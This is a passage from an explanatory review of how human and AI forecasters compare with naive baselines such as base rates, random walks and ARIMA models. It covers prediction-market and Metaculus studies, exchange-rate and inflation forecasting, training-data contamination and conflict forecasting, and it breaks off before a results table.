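Grilo also tested a rule that started at the category rate and moved linearly, reaching 0% by the closing date if the rate was below 50% and 100% if it was above. This rule scored 0.291, worse than always forecasting 50%. Lowering the forecast over time makes sense when a question asks whether something will happen before a deadline and it hasn't happened yet. But on a question about next month's inflation figure, the passing of time is no evidence for either answer.

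The community's lifetime score may also depend on when and how someone looks it up. *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* took an overall figure of 0.126 from Metaculus's track-record page, close to Grilo's 0.127. A reader who later filtered the same page for what should have been the same period reported 0.092 in a comment, without explaining the difference. Using the lower figure would make the crowd's lead over the category rate larger.

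### Language models without search on Polymarket

Li and colleagues tested whether language models can beat a pooled rate when they know only what they learned in training. They drew their 3,000 yes/no questions from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets in nine subject areas. Four versions of Anthropic's Claude and two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 saw the wording of each question and returned a probability. They had no news, market price or other background. On questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025, the scores were:

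| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill against the pooled rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.03 |
| Pooled rate | 0.216 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | −0.08 |

The Claude models beat the pooled rate by a small but statistically significant margin. The larger Qwen model was statistically indistinguishable from the pooled rate, and the smaller one was worse. Newer Claude models did no better than older ones. Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1 on the same questions, and Sonnet 4.6 didn't improve on Sonnet 4.5, even though about 480 of Sonnet 4.6's questions had resolved before its training data ended.

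The models also tended to make the same mistakes. Among the Claude models, the correlation between their squared errors on individual questions averaged 0.53 for events before 2025 and 0.75 for later ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the models give forecasts close to a common base rate when they lack the information to answer. Shared knowledge and shared misconceptions would also produce this pattern.

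Scores by subject are harder to interpret because Li and colleagues don't report subject-level base rates. On 34 geopolitical questions, Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229. The small Qwen model, which did worse than the pooled rate overall, scored 0.149. This suggests many of these questions had odds far from even. If five of the 34 had resolved Yes, forecasting 15% on every question would have scored 0.125, better than every model except Opus 4.1.

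*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) also lacks a base rate for each subject. It found that all the language models it tested did notably better on political questions than on economic ones. Without base rates, this could mean that the models know more about politics, or that more of the political questions had an obvious answer.

Li and colleagues' results are a weak guide to what AI forecasters can do now. The models had no search, so they had no information about events after their training data ended, and even the newest are several generations old. The study also leaves out Polymarket's own prices, so it doesn't show how much better than the pooled rate a well-informed forecaster could have done.

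### Most models below the base rate on Kalshi

Nel's results look much worse for the models. He tested five of them on 300 Kalshi questions that resolved in October and November 2025, giving them each question and its resolution criteria. Only Claude Opus 4.5 beat the pooled rate, scoring 0.227 against 0.241, a skill score of 0.06. The other four scored between 0.339 and 0.433, far worse than forecasting 50% on every question.

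Those four scores probably exaggerate the failure. Nel asked each model for a yes or no answer and for its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes". A model that answers "no" should therefore give a number below 50. Most of the models often didn't:

| Model | "No" answers | Probabilities below 50% | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.227 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.339 |
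| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.346 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.347 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.433 |

GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a probability below 50% only once. The most likely explanation is that it stated its confidence in the answer it had chosen, so "no, 95" meant a 5% chance of Yes. Nel's scoring treats that response as a 95% chance of Yes.

GPT-5.2 picked the right answer 65% of the time, with an average confidence of 80% overall and 77% when it was wrong. If every number it gave was its confidence in its own answer, the paper's averages imply a Brier score of roughly 0.25. That is slightly worse than the pooled rate's score, rather than nearly double it. Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning harms calibration rests partly on GPT-5.2's poor reported score, and this correction would remove most of that evidence.

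All five models picked the right answer 64% to 69% of the time, more often than always answering No, which would have been right about 60% of the time. So they had some information about individual questions, but most of them turned it into poor probabilities or reported the probabilities in the wrong form.

The result for Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't have this problem, but it is less impressive against category rates. Forecasting every question at its category's Yes share, calculated in hindsight, scores 0.224 overall, slightly better than Claude's 0.227. On the 24 election questions, the category rate scores 0.165 and Claude 0.172. Claude also did worse than the category rate on world affairs, economics and financial questions, but there were only 18 of those in total, and a rate fitted to so few outcomes has a large advantage. Claude's lead over the pooled rate came largely from sports and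 entertainment.

### Metaculus's "baseline" is an uninformed guess

Metaculus' Baseline score uses a baseline that gives every outcome the same probability, not its historical frequency. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the baseline is 50% on a yes/no question, one in eight for each option on a question with eight options, and a flat distribution over the range of a numerical question.

For a yes/no forecast at a given moment, the score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 50% scores 0, and certainty in the right answer scores 100. A forecast of 80% scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't.

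A forecaster who uses only a pooled rate can get a positive Baseline score. The expected score of the correct pooled rate depends on the share of questions that resolve Yes:

| Share resolving Yes | Baseline score of the pooled rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 33% | +8 |
| 30% | +12 |
| 10% | +53 |

The average Baseline score on Metaculus's yes/no questions was +13 in November 2023, hardly more than a user would earn by forecasting 30% on every question if 30% of them resolved Yes. This comparison is a little unfair to users because Metaculus averages the score over a question's lifetime and counts zero for any time before a user's first forecast. Even so, a positive Baseline score doesn't show that a forecaster has beaten the historical frequency.

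### Bots with search against professional forecasters

Unlike the Polymarket and Kalshi studies, Metaculus's tournaments test bots that can search for news. Metaculus also scores each forecast as it stands at a fixed time, so late updates can't inflate the result.

Forty-four bots competed on 402 questions in the tournament at the end of 2024. The software engineer Phil Godzin built the winning bot, which gathered news from two services and averaged several runs of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Godzin told the models in their instructions that they had been overconfident in the past, and he gave them a pooled rate, the 35% of Metaculus questions that resolve Yes.

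Metaculus reports that the bot's average forecast was 26 percentage points higher on questions that resolved Yes than on those that resolved No. The difference was 44 points for the professionals' median forecast, and it would be zero for a pooled rate, which gives every question the same forecast. The bot and the professionals were both well calibrated, so the professionals' lead came from better discrimination between questions that resolved Yes and those that resolved No.

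The bot's Baseline score supports the same conclusion. It averaged 29 on the questions that only bots answered. If No was about twice as common as Yes on those questions, as it was on the questions that the professionals also answered, a pooled rate would have scored about 8. The top bots scored 62 in the previous tournament, and Metaculus attributes the fall to its choice of more uncertain questions. A pooled rate alone would score 62 on a set in which about 7.5% of questions resolved Yes, so the higher score isn't evidence of greater skill.

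Search can improve a forecast, but it can also fail. In one of their better forecasts, the professionals knew that Nvidia was worth $3.6 trillion and gave it a 72% chance of being the world's most valuable company at the end of 2024. Godzin's bot used an incorrect figure of $1.2 trillion and gave it a 3% chance. Nvidia didn't finish first, so the bot scored better on that question.

Metaculus compares the professionals with a team of top bots by a head-to-head score. On yes/no questions, this is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals'. A score of zero means equal accuracy, and −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower in relative terms. Wilson gives the whole series:

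| Tournament | Bots' score against professionals | Professionals significantly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the data are consistent with a modest lead for either the bots or the professionals. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot, but by summer only four of the ten did.

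These results don't measure how far the bots are ahead of a base rate. No base-rate rule appears among the leading entrants that Metaculus lists for spring 2026, and the 65 bots it ran itself were all language models with the same instructions. A base-rate bot would be easy to build for yes/no questions, but a pooled Yes rate can't be used to forecast a number, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver.

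Some of the tournament's bots do consider base rates and the status quo in their own reasoning. Metaculus instructs its house bots to state the status-quo outcome before forecasting, and tells them that good forecasters give it extra weight because the world usually changes slowly. Metaculus also surveyed bot makers about their methods after the fall 2025 tournament. Among the prize winners, 40% of the top 15 said that their bots calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the lower half. This doesn't show that the base rates caused the higher scores, since better developers may do many things differently.

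### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

Humans and AI systems compete directly in the Metaculus Cup. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, each season has about fifty questions, such as who will win Nepal's elections and whether the US will attack Iran. Humans took the first two places in the spring 2026 Cup, and a system from the company Preseen came third.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Cup for the first time, and other AIs finished second and fifth. The Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang built the winner, spending less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. His bot beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres.

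The leaderboard in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows a bot already leading on 20 August, with humans second and third and bots fourth and fifth, so the result was not a fluke of the last few days. De Neufville works with Preseen, but a year earlier he wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

With only fifty questions, luck could decide the top rankings, and the human entrants aren't necessarily the best forecasters in the world. The Cup also doesn't test forecasts over several years, because its questions resolve within about four months.

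The reported results don't include a score for a base-rate entrant in the Cup either. Such an entrant would be at a disadvantage unless it kept updating, because the Cup rewards being close to the right answer for as long as possible. A bot that checks the news every hour can gain an advantage over a fixed historical rate, as the Metaculus community did in Grilo's comparison.

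## Random walks and trend extrapolation for economic series

Whether a bond yield will be above 4.4% in four months depends mostly on where the yield is now and how far it usually moves. A platform's historical Yes rate is little help in judging this, so simple rules for economic questions start from the past values of the series.

### Rules for extending a series

Let y be the latest value of a monthly series and h the number of months until the forecast date.

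A random-walk forecast treats each month's change as unpredictable and zero on average, so the expected value at any horizon is the latest value. This is the status-quo forecast for a numeric series. If the monthly changes are independent and each has a standard deviation of s, the total change over h months has a standard deviation of s√h, so a horizon four times as long doubles the uncertainty.

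A random walk with drift adds the average monthly change, m:

forecast = y + mh

The usual estimate of m is the latest value minus the first, divided by the number of months between them. The forecast extends a straight line drawn from the first observation to the last, so it depends on where the data start. Suppose a yield rose from 3.0% to 4.2% over two years but stood at 4.5% six months ago. Its estimated drift is +0.05 percentage points a month if the data start two years ago and −0.05 if they start six months ago, so choosing the starting date is another form of the reference-class problem.

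A seasonal repeat uses the latest value from the same time of year, so the forecast for next December's retail sales is last December's figure. This suits series with strong seasonal swings but leaves out any growth since the previous year.

A first-order autoregressive model assumes that a series drifts back towards its long-run average, μ:

forecast = μ + φ^h × (y − μ)

The parameter φ is the share of the gap between the current value and the historical mean that remains after each month. If unemployment is 5%, its historical mean is 4% and φ is 0.9, then 53% of the gap is left after six months and the forecast is 4.5%. Setting φ to 1 gives the random-walk forecast, and setting it to 0 gives the historical mean.

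An ARIMA model allows for more past values and for past errors. It first replaces the series with its month-to-month changes, and repeats this step if necessary, d times in all. The resulting series z then follows

z(t) = c + φ₁z(t−1) + … + φₚz(t−p) + e(t) + θ₁e(t−1) + … + θ_q e(t−q)

where e(t) is the unpredictable part of month t, p is the number of past values used and q is the number of past errors. A random walk is the case with d = 1, p = q = 0 and c = 0, and a non-zero c adds drift. Software known as AutoARIMA tries many combinations and keeps the one that fits best after a penalty for extra parameters. Since it follows a fixed procedure and makes no judgment about the particular question, it still counts as a naive baseline, though a demanding one.

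### From a value to a probability

Forecasting questions usually ask for a probability. If the monthly changes follow a normal distribution, the chance that a series will be above a threshold K after h months is

p = 1 − Φ((K − y − mh) / (s√h))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fraction measures how many standard deviations separate the threshold from the expected value.

Suppose that an interest rate is 4.2%, its monthly changes have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and it has no drift. The chance that it will be above 4.4% in four months is 1 − Φ(0.2 / (0.1 × 2)) = 1 − Φ(1), or about 16%. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

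| Assumption | Chance of being above 4.4% |
|---|---|
| Four months, no drift | 16% |
| One month instead of four | 2% |
| Twelve months instead of four | 28% |
| Upward drift of 0.02 points a month | 27% |
| Monthly deviation of 0.15 instead of 0.1 | 25% |

The estimate of volatility, s, matters about as much as the drift, so two forecasters who both expect "no change" can still give quite different probabilities. A forecaster who knows when a market is likely to be volatile can beat a random walk with a fixed s without knowing which way prices will move.

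The formula covers only the value on the final date. The probability that a price reaches the threshold at any time before then is about twice as high, if the price trades continuously and has no drift. Once such a price touches the threshold, it is equally likely to finish above or below it, so only half of the paths that touch the threshold finish above it. With the numbers above, the probability rises from 16% to 32%.

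Normal distributions also underestimate how often extreme changes occur in many financial series, so the formula tends to give probabilities that are too low for prices far from the current one.

### Will it be higher than today?

When the threshold is today's value and there is no drift, the fraction in the formula is zero and p is 50% at any horizon. This is close to right for a share price over a few days. Drift matters more over longer periods because it grows in proportion to h, while the uncertainty grows only with √h. If a stock index gains 0.6% a month on average with a standard deviation of 4.5%, the chance that it will be higher is 55% after one month and 68% after a year.

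For a central bank's policy rate, 50% would be a bad forecast of the chance of an increase. The rate changes only when policymakers decide to change it, and it usually stays the same. If a bank changes its rate at one meeting in ten, and half of the changes are increases, the chance of an increase at the next meeting is 5%. In a month without a meeting, the chance is close to zero.

Many other series also stay unchanged more often than the share price but less often than the policy rate. A published unemployment rate has one decimal place, so it often repeats the previous month's figure. If it does so in 30% of months and otherwise rises and falls equally often, the chance of an increase is 35%. ForecastBench uses templates to generate this kind of question about many different series, so a forecaster can gain a lot of accuracy just by knowing how often each one stays the same.

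### Measuring errors against the last value

Economists often judge a forecast by its root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared miss. Theil's U, in the version most common today, divides this by the random walk's error on the same dates:

U = forecaster's root mean squared error / random walk's root mean squared error

A U of 1 means that the forecaster tied with the baseline, and a U below 1 means that the forecaster did better. Since the skill score for squared errors is 1 − U², a U of 0.9 corresponds to a skill of 0.19.

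The mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, uses absolute misses:

MASE = average miss in the test period / average miss of a naive rule in the earlier data

For monthly data with a yearly pattern, the naive rule usually repeats the value from the same month a year earlier. Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides a forecaster's mean absolute error by the naive rule's error on earlier data, so a MASE below 1 doesn't show that the forecaster beat the naive rule in the test period. If the economy became calmer, everyone's MASE could be below 1, including the naive rule's. Comparing the two in the test period therefore requires the naive rule's MASE for that period.

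### Exchange rates and the random walk

The random walk became the standard benchmark for exchange-rate models after Meese and Rogoff (1983) tested the leading theories of the time in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*. These theories explained exchange rates through money supplies, national incomes, interest rates, expected inflation and trade balances. Their equations fitted past data reasonably well, but few economists had checked whether the equations could forecast exchange rates.

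Meese and Rogoff tested three models on the dollar's value against the pound, the German mark, the yen and a trade-weighted group of currencies. They estimated each model on data from March 1973 to November 1976 and forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead. They then added data one month at a time until June 1981, estimating the models again and making new forecasts each time.

They also gave the models the actual future values of money supplies, incomes and other inputs, so bad forecasts of those inputs couldn't explain a failure. In the main comparison, none of the three had a lower root mean squared error than the random walk at any horizon. They repeated the test with price levels in place of money supplies, in case people's demand for money had shifted. The table shows the errors, which are approximately percentages of the exchange rate:

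| Exchange rate | Random walk, 1 month | Random walk, 12 months | Best of the three models, 12 months | Theil's U of best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 3.17 | 12.98 | 15.25 | 1.17 |
| Dollar/yen | 3.70 | 18.31 | 20.55 | 1.12 |
| Dollar/pound | 2.56 | 9.96 | 12.28 | 1.23 |
| Trade-weighted dollar | 1.99 | 8.65 | 9.45 | 1.09 |

Some of the many other versions tested beat the random walk. Adding drift slightly improved forecasts for the pound at six and twelve months but made them much worse for the yen. A statistical model with the trend removed beat the random walk for the yen at the same horizons. No method beat it consistently across currencies, and with so many combinations, a few would probably have done so by chance.

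The random walk was also inaccurate, with a typical error of 18% for the yen after a year. The √h rule gives a much smaller error of 12.8% (3.70% × √12). A forecaster using the rule would have put the chance of the yen's price rising by more than about 10% in a year at 22%, whereas the larger error implies 29%. The test covered less than five years, so the larger error could reflect one or two long swings in the yen rather than a lasting pattern.

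### How a wrong model can still win

A random walk can beat a more realistic model because it has no parameters to estimate. Suppose an exchange rate drifts back to its average with a monthly autoregressive coefficient φ of 0.98. Assuming that φ is 1 raises the expected squared error at one month by a factor of (1 − φ)/(1 + φ), or about 1%. Estimating φ and the average from 45 months of data, the amount available for Meese and Rogoff's first forecast, raises it by roughly 2/45, or 4%. The random walk would therefore tend to forecast more accurately.

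Meese and Rogoff doubted that estimation error was the main cause, because the models still failed at horizons of less than a year when they fixed the coefficients at values from economic theory and earlier research. They suggested that the models might not capture expectations well. Today's exchange rate depends partly on what traders think will happen years from now, and published money-supply figures don't measure those expectations.

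Their follow-up, *Was It Real?* (1985), introduced a statistical test suited to overlapping long-range forecasts and found that the models did somewhat less badly in the early 1980s. Other economists later found exceptions in the Australian, New Zealand and Canadian dollars. World commodity prices help to explain movements in these currencies, even in data not used to estimate the relationship. The original result also applies less clearly to emerging economies, where differences in inflation and interest rates are often much larger.

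Beating the random walk became the usual criterion for exchange-rate models, according to the research summary *Exchange Rate Models*. Although this is a demanding test of forecasting, it is a poor way to judge whether a theory is true, because a correct theory can fail if traders have already acted on everything it predicts.

### Inflation and the Phillips curve

A similarly embarrassing result appeared for US inflation in 2001. The Phillips curve links inflation to unemployment. In its modern form, it predicts that inflation will rise when unemployment is below the NAIRU, the unemployment rate at which inflation stays constant, and fall when unemployment is above it.

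Atkeson and Ohanian (2001), in *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, compared three sets of forecasts based on the Phillips curve with a naive forecast that inflation over the next year would equal inflation over the past year. None of the three was more accurate than the naive forecast, or better than a coin flip at predicting whether inflation would rise or fall.

In *The Magic's Gone*, Clement (2001) reports that from 1984 to 1999 the naive forecast was 88% more accurate than the textbook Phillips curve, which presumably means the curve's error was 1.88 times as large. The naive forecast was also at least 4% more accurate than a model using an index of 85 economic indicators, and about as accurate as a model using present and past unemployment and inflation.

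The textbook curve did badly because the relationship had changed. In data from 1960 to 1983, an unemployment rate of 5% pointed to a rise in inflation of 0.6 percentage points over the following year. By 1984–1999, even 4% unemployment pointed to a rise of only about a quarter of a point. A forecaster who used the old relationship would have kept predicting increases that didn't come. Possible causes of such a shift include changes in expected inflation, the age of the workforce and productivity, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Can the Phillips Curve Help Forecast Inflation?*

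Atkeson and Ohanian recommended that economists abandon the search for a better Phillips-curve forecast, but later research has only partly supported them. Their exact result depends on the years and horizon, and some Phillips curves beat the naive forecast in other periods. Tests against better baselines support their broader conclusion. One such baseline separates inflation into a slow-moving trend and temporary noise, and lets the typical size of both vary over time. Since about 1985, Phillips-curve forecasts haven't beaten baselines of this kind on average.

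The naive forecast also benefited from using inflation over a whole year, which averages out much of the noise in individual quarters. Repeating the latest quarter's inflation would have carried that noise into the forecast.

### Professional forecasters by horizon

Atkeson and Ohanian compared the same naive rule with inflation forecasts by the staff of the US Federal Reserve, who have a large research budget and use much more than one equation. The staff's forecasts from 1984 to 1996 were no more accurate than the rule, with an error ratio of 1.01.

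Before 1985, both the Fed's staff and private forecasters predicted US inflation and output better than a random walk. After 1985, their advantage was statistically detectable only in forecasts for the current quarter. Between 1992 and 2001, the Fed still forecast inflation better than commercial forecasters, but only at very short horizons.

Professionals have an advantage at short horizons because some of the answer is already public. For example, suppose the question is whether core CPI inflation will be above 3% next month, and the latest 12-month rate is 3.2%. The next 12-month rate will drop the oldest monthly change and add a new one. If the oldest was 0.5% and a new one is typically 0.2%, the expected rate is about 2.9%. With a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points for the new month, the chance of a rate above 3% is about 16%. A random walk that starts at 3.2% and has a standard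 deviation of 0.15 points would give a 91% chance.

A forecaster could program this subtraction in a few minutes. Beating the random walk on next month's inflation may therefore show only that the forecaster looked up last year's figures. This advantage disappears for forecasts a year ahead, because all twelve monthly changes are still unknown.

Professionals' skill can decline even as their forecasts become more accurate, because skill is measured relative to the naive forecast. Inflation and growth were much more stable after the mid-1980s, so the naive forecast's errors fell sharply. Suppose the naive forecast misses by 2 percentage points and a professional by 1.5 in a turbulent period, and both miss by 0.6 in a calm one. The professional's skill falls from 0.44 to zero even though the professional's forecasts are much more accurate. Across many US series, including economic activity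 and interest rates, the relative accuracy of forecasts based on large sets of indicators fell by about 30%.

### AI models on US economic data from 2025 and 2026

Time-series foundation models are neural networks that learn from large numbers of series and can then forecast new ones without further training. Google released one, TimesFM-3, on 31 August 2026. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) compared it with older methods on 101 monthly series from FRED-MD, a database of US economic statistics. Each method forecast the 18 months from January 2025 to June 2026, using the preceding 240 months of data.

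| Method | Mean MASE | Median MASE | Mean MASE, November 2025 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoARIMA | 0.540 | 0.411 | 0.722 |
| TiRex (foundation model) | 0.556 | 0.439 | 0.746 |
| Average of three classical methods | 0.556 | 0.445 | 0.756 |
| Chronos-2 (foundation model) | 0.593 | 0.424 | 0.808 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.607 | 0.426 | 0.857 |
| Seasonal repeat | 0.896 | 0.664 | 1.145 |

AutoARIMA had the lowest average error, although the difference between TimesFM-3 and the other methods was statistically significant only for the seasonal repeat. TimesFM-3's median error was close to AutoARIMA's, but its mean error was higher because it extended a recent movement much too far on a few series. For example, after the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates, it forecast a much larger decline than followed.

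The test has no last-value baseline, which matters because the seasonal repeat is weak on series that grow. The seasonal repeat's forecast for January 2026, for example, is the value from January 2024. On a series that rises by the same amount each month, it would miss by an average of 16 months' growth over the 18 months. Repeating December 2024's value would miss by an average of 9.5 months' growth, or 41% less. AutoARIMA's average error was 40% below the seasonal repeat's, so its lead doesn't show that it would have beaten a random walk.

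AutoARIMA's prediction intervals were also too wide. Its 80% intervals contained the outcome 91% of the time, compared with 84% for TimesFM-3. If errors were normally distributed, a forecaster who used such intervals to answer threshold questions would assign about 23% to an event with a true probability of 16%. The method with the best average value may therefore not give the best probabilities.

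Ebrahim and colleagues also tested the models on artificial series, including one that grows and then levels off near 200. Over 48 steps, TimesFM-3 forecast a fall to 128, although the series stayed flat. Its MASE was 8.37, against 2.51 for AutoARIMA and 1.11 for repeating the last value. TimesFM-3 was much more reliable over 12 steps. Its error was at most 1.31 times the best method's in all 36 tests, while every classical method had an error at least 2.2 times the best method's in at least one test.

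### Language models on market prices

Language models can read both news and prices, which should help if the news contains something that prices don't yet reflect. *LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) gave models 14 days of prices and dated news events, and asked for prices over the next three or seven days. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the price. The language-model row shows the lowest average error in each column among five models tested with and without news.

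| Forecaster | Stocks, 3 days | Stocks, 7 days | Commodities, 3 days | Commodities, 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 2.539 | 3.619 | 2.540 | 3.236 |
| Best language-model result | 2.606 | 3.751 | 2.620 | 3.285 |
| Chronos-2 | 2.691 | 3.934 | 2.734 | 3.630 |
| TimesFM-3 | 2.909 | 4.157 | 2.840 | 3.741 |
| Historical mean | 4.865 | 5.619 | 4.325 | 4.763 |

All 40 language-model results were worse than forecasting the last value, but the best were only 1.5% to 3.6% worse, so the models had largely learned to predict prices close to the current one. The historical mean did much worse because it gives weight to outdated prices.

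Tan and colleagues conclude that forecasting exact market prices is inherently infeasible. Their results are consistent with that view but can't prove it, because they cover only a few months and a handful of models. The results also concern only the expected price. A model might still be able to predict when a price is likely to move a lot, which would help it on questions about whether the price will cross a threshold.

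The models also predicted whether large companies' shares would rise, fall or stay about level the next day. When given news, the 16 models were right 37% to 44% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. In LEAF's breakdown of large-company price changes, about 42% were falls, 40% were rises and 18% were roughly level. If the one-day test had a similar mix, always answering "fall" would have matched or beaten almost every model.

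Some models' predictability ratings may reflect whether they have useful information. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 52% of the one-day questions it rated most predictable and 35% of those it rated least predictable. This pattern disappeared when the model had no access to news.

Results on the same benchmark are very different for series that no market has priced. With access to news, Claude Opus 5, which isn't in the price table, beat a baseline that repeats the latest 24 hours by 31% on electricity demand and 25% on weather over three days. Part of the weather gain probably came from official forecasts in the news. But even without news, the model beat the baseline by 21% on electricity demand, so its narrow lead over random guessing on share direction doesn't mean that it can't work with numbers.

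In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) find no good evidence that language models extrapolate numbers better than specialised methods. They describe a test in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it. Any advantage language models have is more likely to come from reading about events that haven't yet affected the series.

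### Familiar and novel futures

A policy change can take an economy outside the range of its recent history, for example by setting tariffs at a level not seen in living memory. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar et al., 2026) tests extrapolation to new conditions using simulated data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. In each task, the forecaster sees how a series responded to past changes in certain inputs, is given the future inputs, and predicts the response. In a familiar future, the inputs repeat an earlier event, while in a novel future they go beyond the historical range.

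The table shows each forecaster's skill, the percentage by which it reduced the error of repeating the last value:

| Forecaster | All tasks | Familiar futures | Novel futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, high reasoning effort | 72.5% | 84.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning effort | 70.0% | 84.3% | 42.6% |
| TimesFM-3 | 61.6% | about 75% | about 42% |
| TS-ICL (foundation model) | 61.3% | 80.4% | 23.6% |
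| XGBoost (decision trees) | 42.9% | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| Linear regression | 26.2% | 49.0% | −6.7% |

The last value is an easy baseline to beat here, because every task involves a change that moves the series away from it. Even a linear regression has half the baseline's error when the future repeats the past. The drop in skill on novel futures is more informative, because the baseline's forecast is the same whether the future is novel or repeats the past. Claude's skill on novel futures was 75% when a single input changed, but only 19% when five changed at once.

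Meese and Rogoff also gave their exchange-rate models the true future values of the inputs, and the models were still less accurate than a forecast that repeated the last value. The simulated systems are much easier to forecast than an economy, however, because the link between inputs and outcome stays the same throughout each task, whereas the link between unemployment and inflation weakened within a few decades. High skill on WhatIf-Bench therefore shows that a model can learn a stable relationship from examples, but not that it would notice when an economic relationship had changed.

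### When a forecast is a memory

Economists have long tested forecasting methods by hiding the later part of a series and having the method predict it. This may not work with a language model, because if its training data include the later figures, it can recall them instead of forecasting. The risk is especially high for inflation, unemployment and share prices, because news reports and public databases repeat the same numbers many times. Xu and colleagues call this problem parametric leakage, since the answers are stored in the model's parameters.

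Tan and colleagues measured the effect by giving two models the same kind of share-price task for two periods. One ran from January 2023 to June 2024, before the models' training data ended, and the other from October 2025 to April 2026, afterwards. The models saw only past prices and had to choose between rise, fall and roughly level:

| Shares and horizon | Gemini 3.1 Pro, before | Gemini 3.1 Pro, after | Claude Opus 4.6, before | Claude Opus 4.6, after |
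|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies, 1 day | 66.9% | 37.3% | 44.7% | 37.8% |
| Large companies, 2 days | 73.1% | 41.3% | 47.3% | 38.0% |
| Mid-sized companies, 3 months | 86.9% | 40.8% | 74.7% | 34.9% |
| Mid-sized companies, 6 months | 92.4% | 46.0% | 83.0% | 42.2% |

Tan and colleagues report that accuracy was 147% higher on average in the earlier period, including results for a version with five possible answers. Two very large increases for Claude account for half of that average. The median increase was about 99%, which is still roughly a doubling.

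Markets also behaved differently in the two periods. If most shares rose in 2023, a model that usually predicted a rise would have done well without memorizing anything. This might explain part of the difference at six months, but it can hardly explain how Gemini got two thirds of one-day movements right, since daily prices rise and fall almost equally often. Claude's one-day accuracy changed much less, perhaps because it had memorized the general course of the market but not individual days.

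Contamination affects specialised models too. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a review of 401 datasets used to test 22 foundation models, which found that only about 6% of the datasets had never appeared in any model's training data. An overlap of 0.1% can change a model's average percentage error by 8 to 29 points.

Their own FRED-MD test reduces this danger. They state that the data from November 2025 onwards came after the release of every model they tested, but TimesFM-3 came out in August 2026. For that model, the test relies on Google's documentation, which lists November 2023 as the end of its real-world training data. The test also used the August 2026 version of the database, so the history up to December 2024 included revisions that no forecaster had at the time. Every method received the same revised figures, so the comparison is fair, but all of them may look slightly better than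 they would have in real use.

Contamination, where an AI model's training data covers the events being forecast, improves the model's score but not that of a random walk, which uses only earlier values of the series. In a test on old data, the model's apparent skill over "no change" therefore mixes forecasting with recall. Prompting the model to ignore later events may not separate the two, since it may not be able to identify which of its predictions rely on recall.

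## No-change forecasts of armed conflict

Forecasters can extend monthly death tolls from armed conflict with the same kinds of rules they use for an inflation rate, but most of the tolls are zero. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports zeros in 87% of country-months (one country in one month) and in 99% of months for map squares about 55 km across. A forecaster who predicts zero deaths everywhere is therefore usually right. Wars also tend to continue once they have begun, so repeating recent death tolls can forecast many of the other months.

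The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) counts deaths in organised violence, including state-based conflict, in which at least one side is a government. ACLED, which also supplies some ForecastBench questions, records individual events of political violence and protest from news reports, non-governmental organisations and governments. ACLED misses more events in countries with little media access, according to *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026), so some months may look quiet only because reports are missing.

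### Forecasting changes in deaths, 2020/21

The Violence Early-Warning System (VIEWS) is a forecasting project of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. Its first competition drew 15 teams, according to Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi (2022), in *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition*. The teams forecast how state-based deaths would change in African countries or map squares, two to seven months ahead. They made real forecasts for October 2020 to March 2021, and retrospective ones for 2017 to 2019 as a larger test. The quantity to forecast was

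change = log(deaths in the target month + 1) − log(deaths in the latest known month + 1)

On this scale, a rise from 0 to 10 deaths counts as much as a rise from 10 to 120. The status-quo forecast is a change of zero.

The organisers used two main accuracy scores, the mean squared error and a new score called TADDA. Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023), in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions*, give the country-level results for 2017 to 2019 (lower is better):

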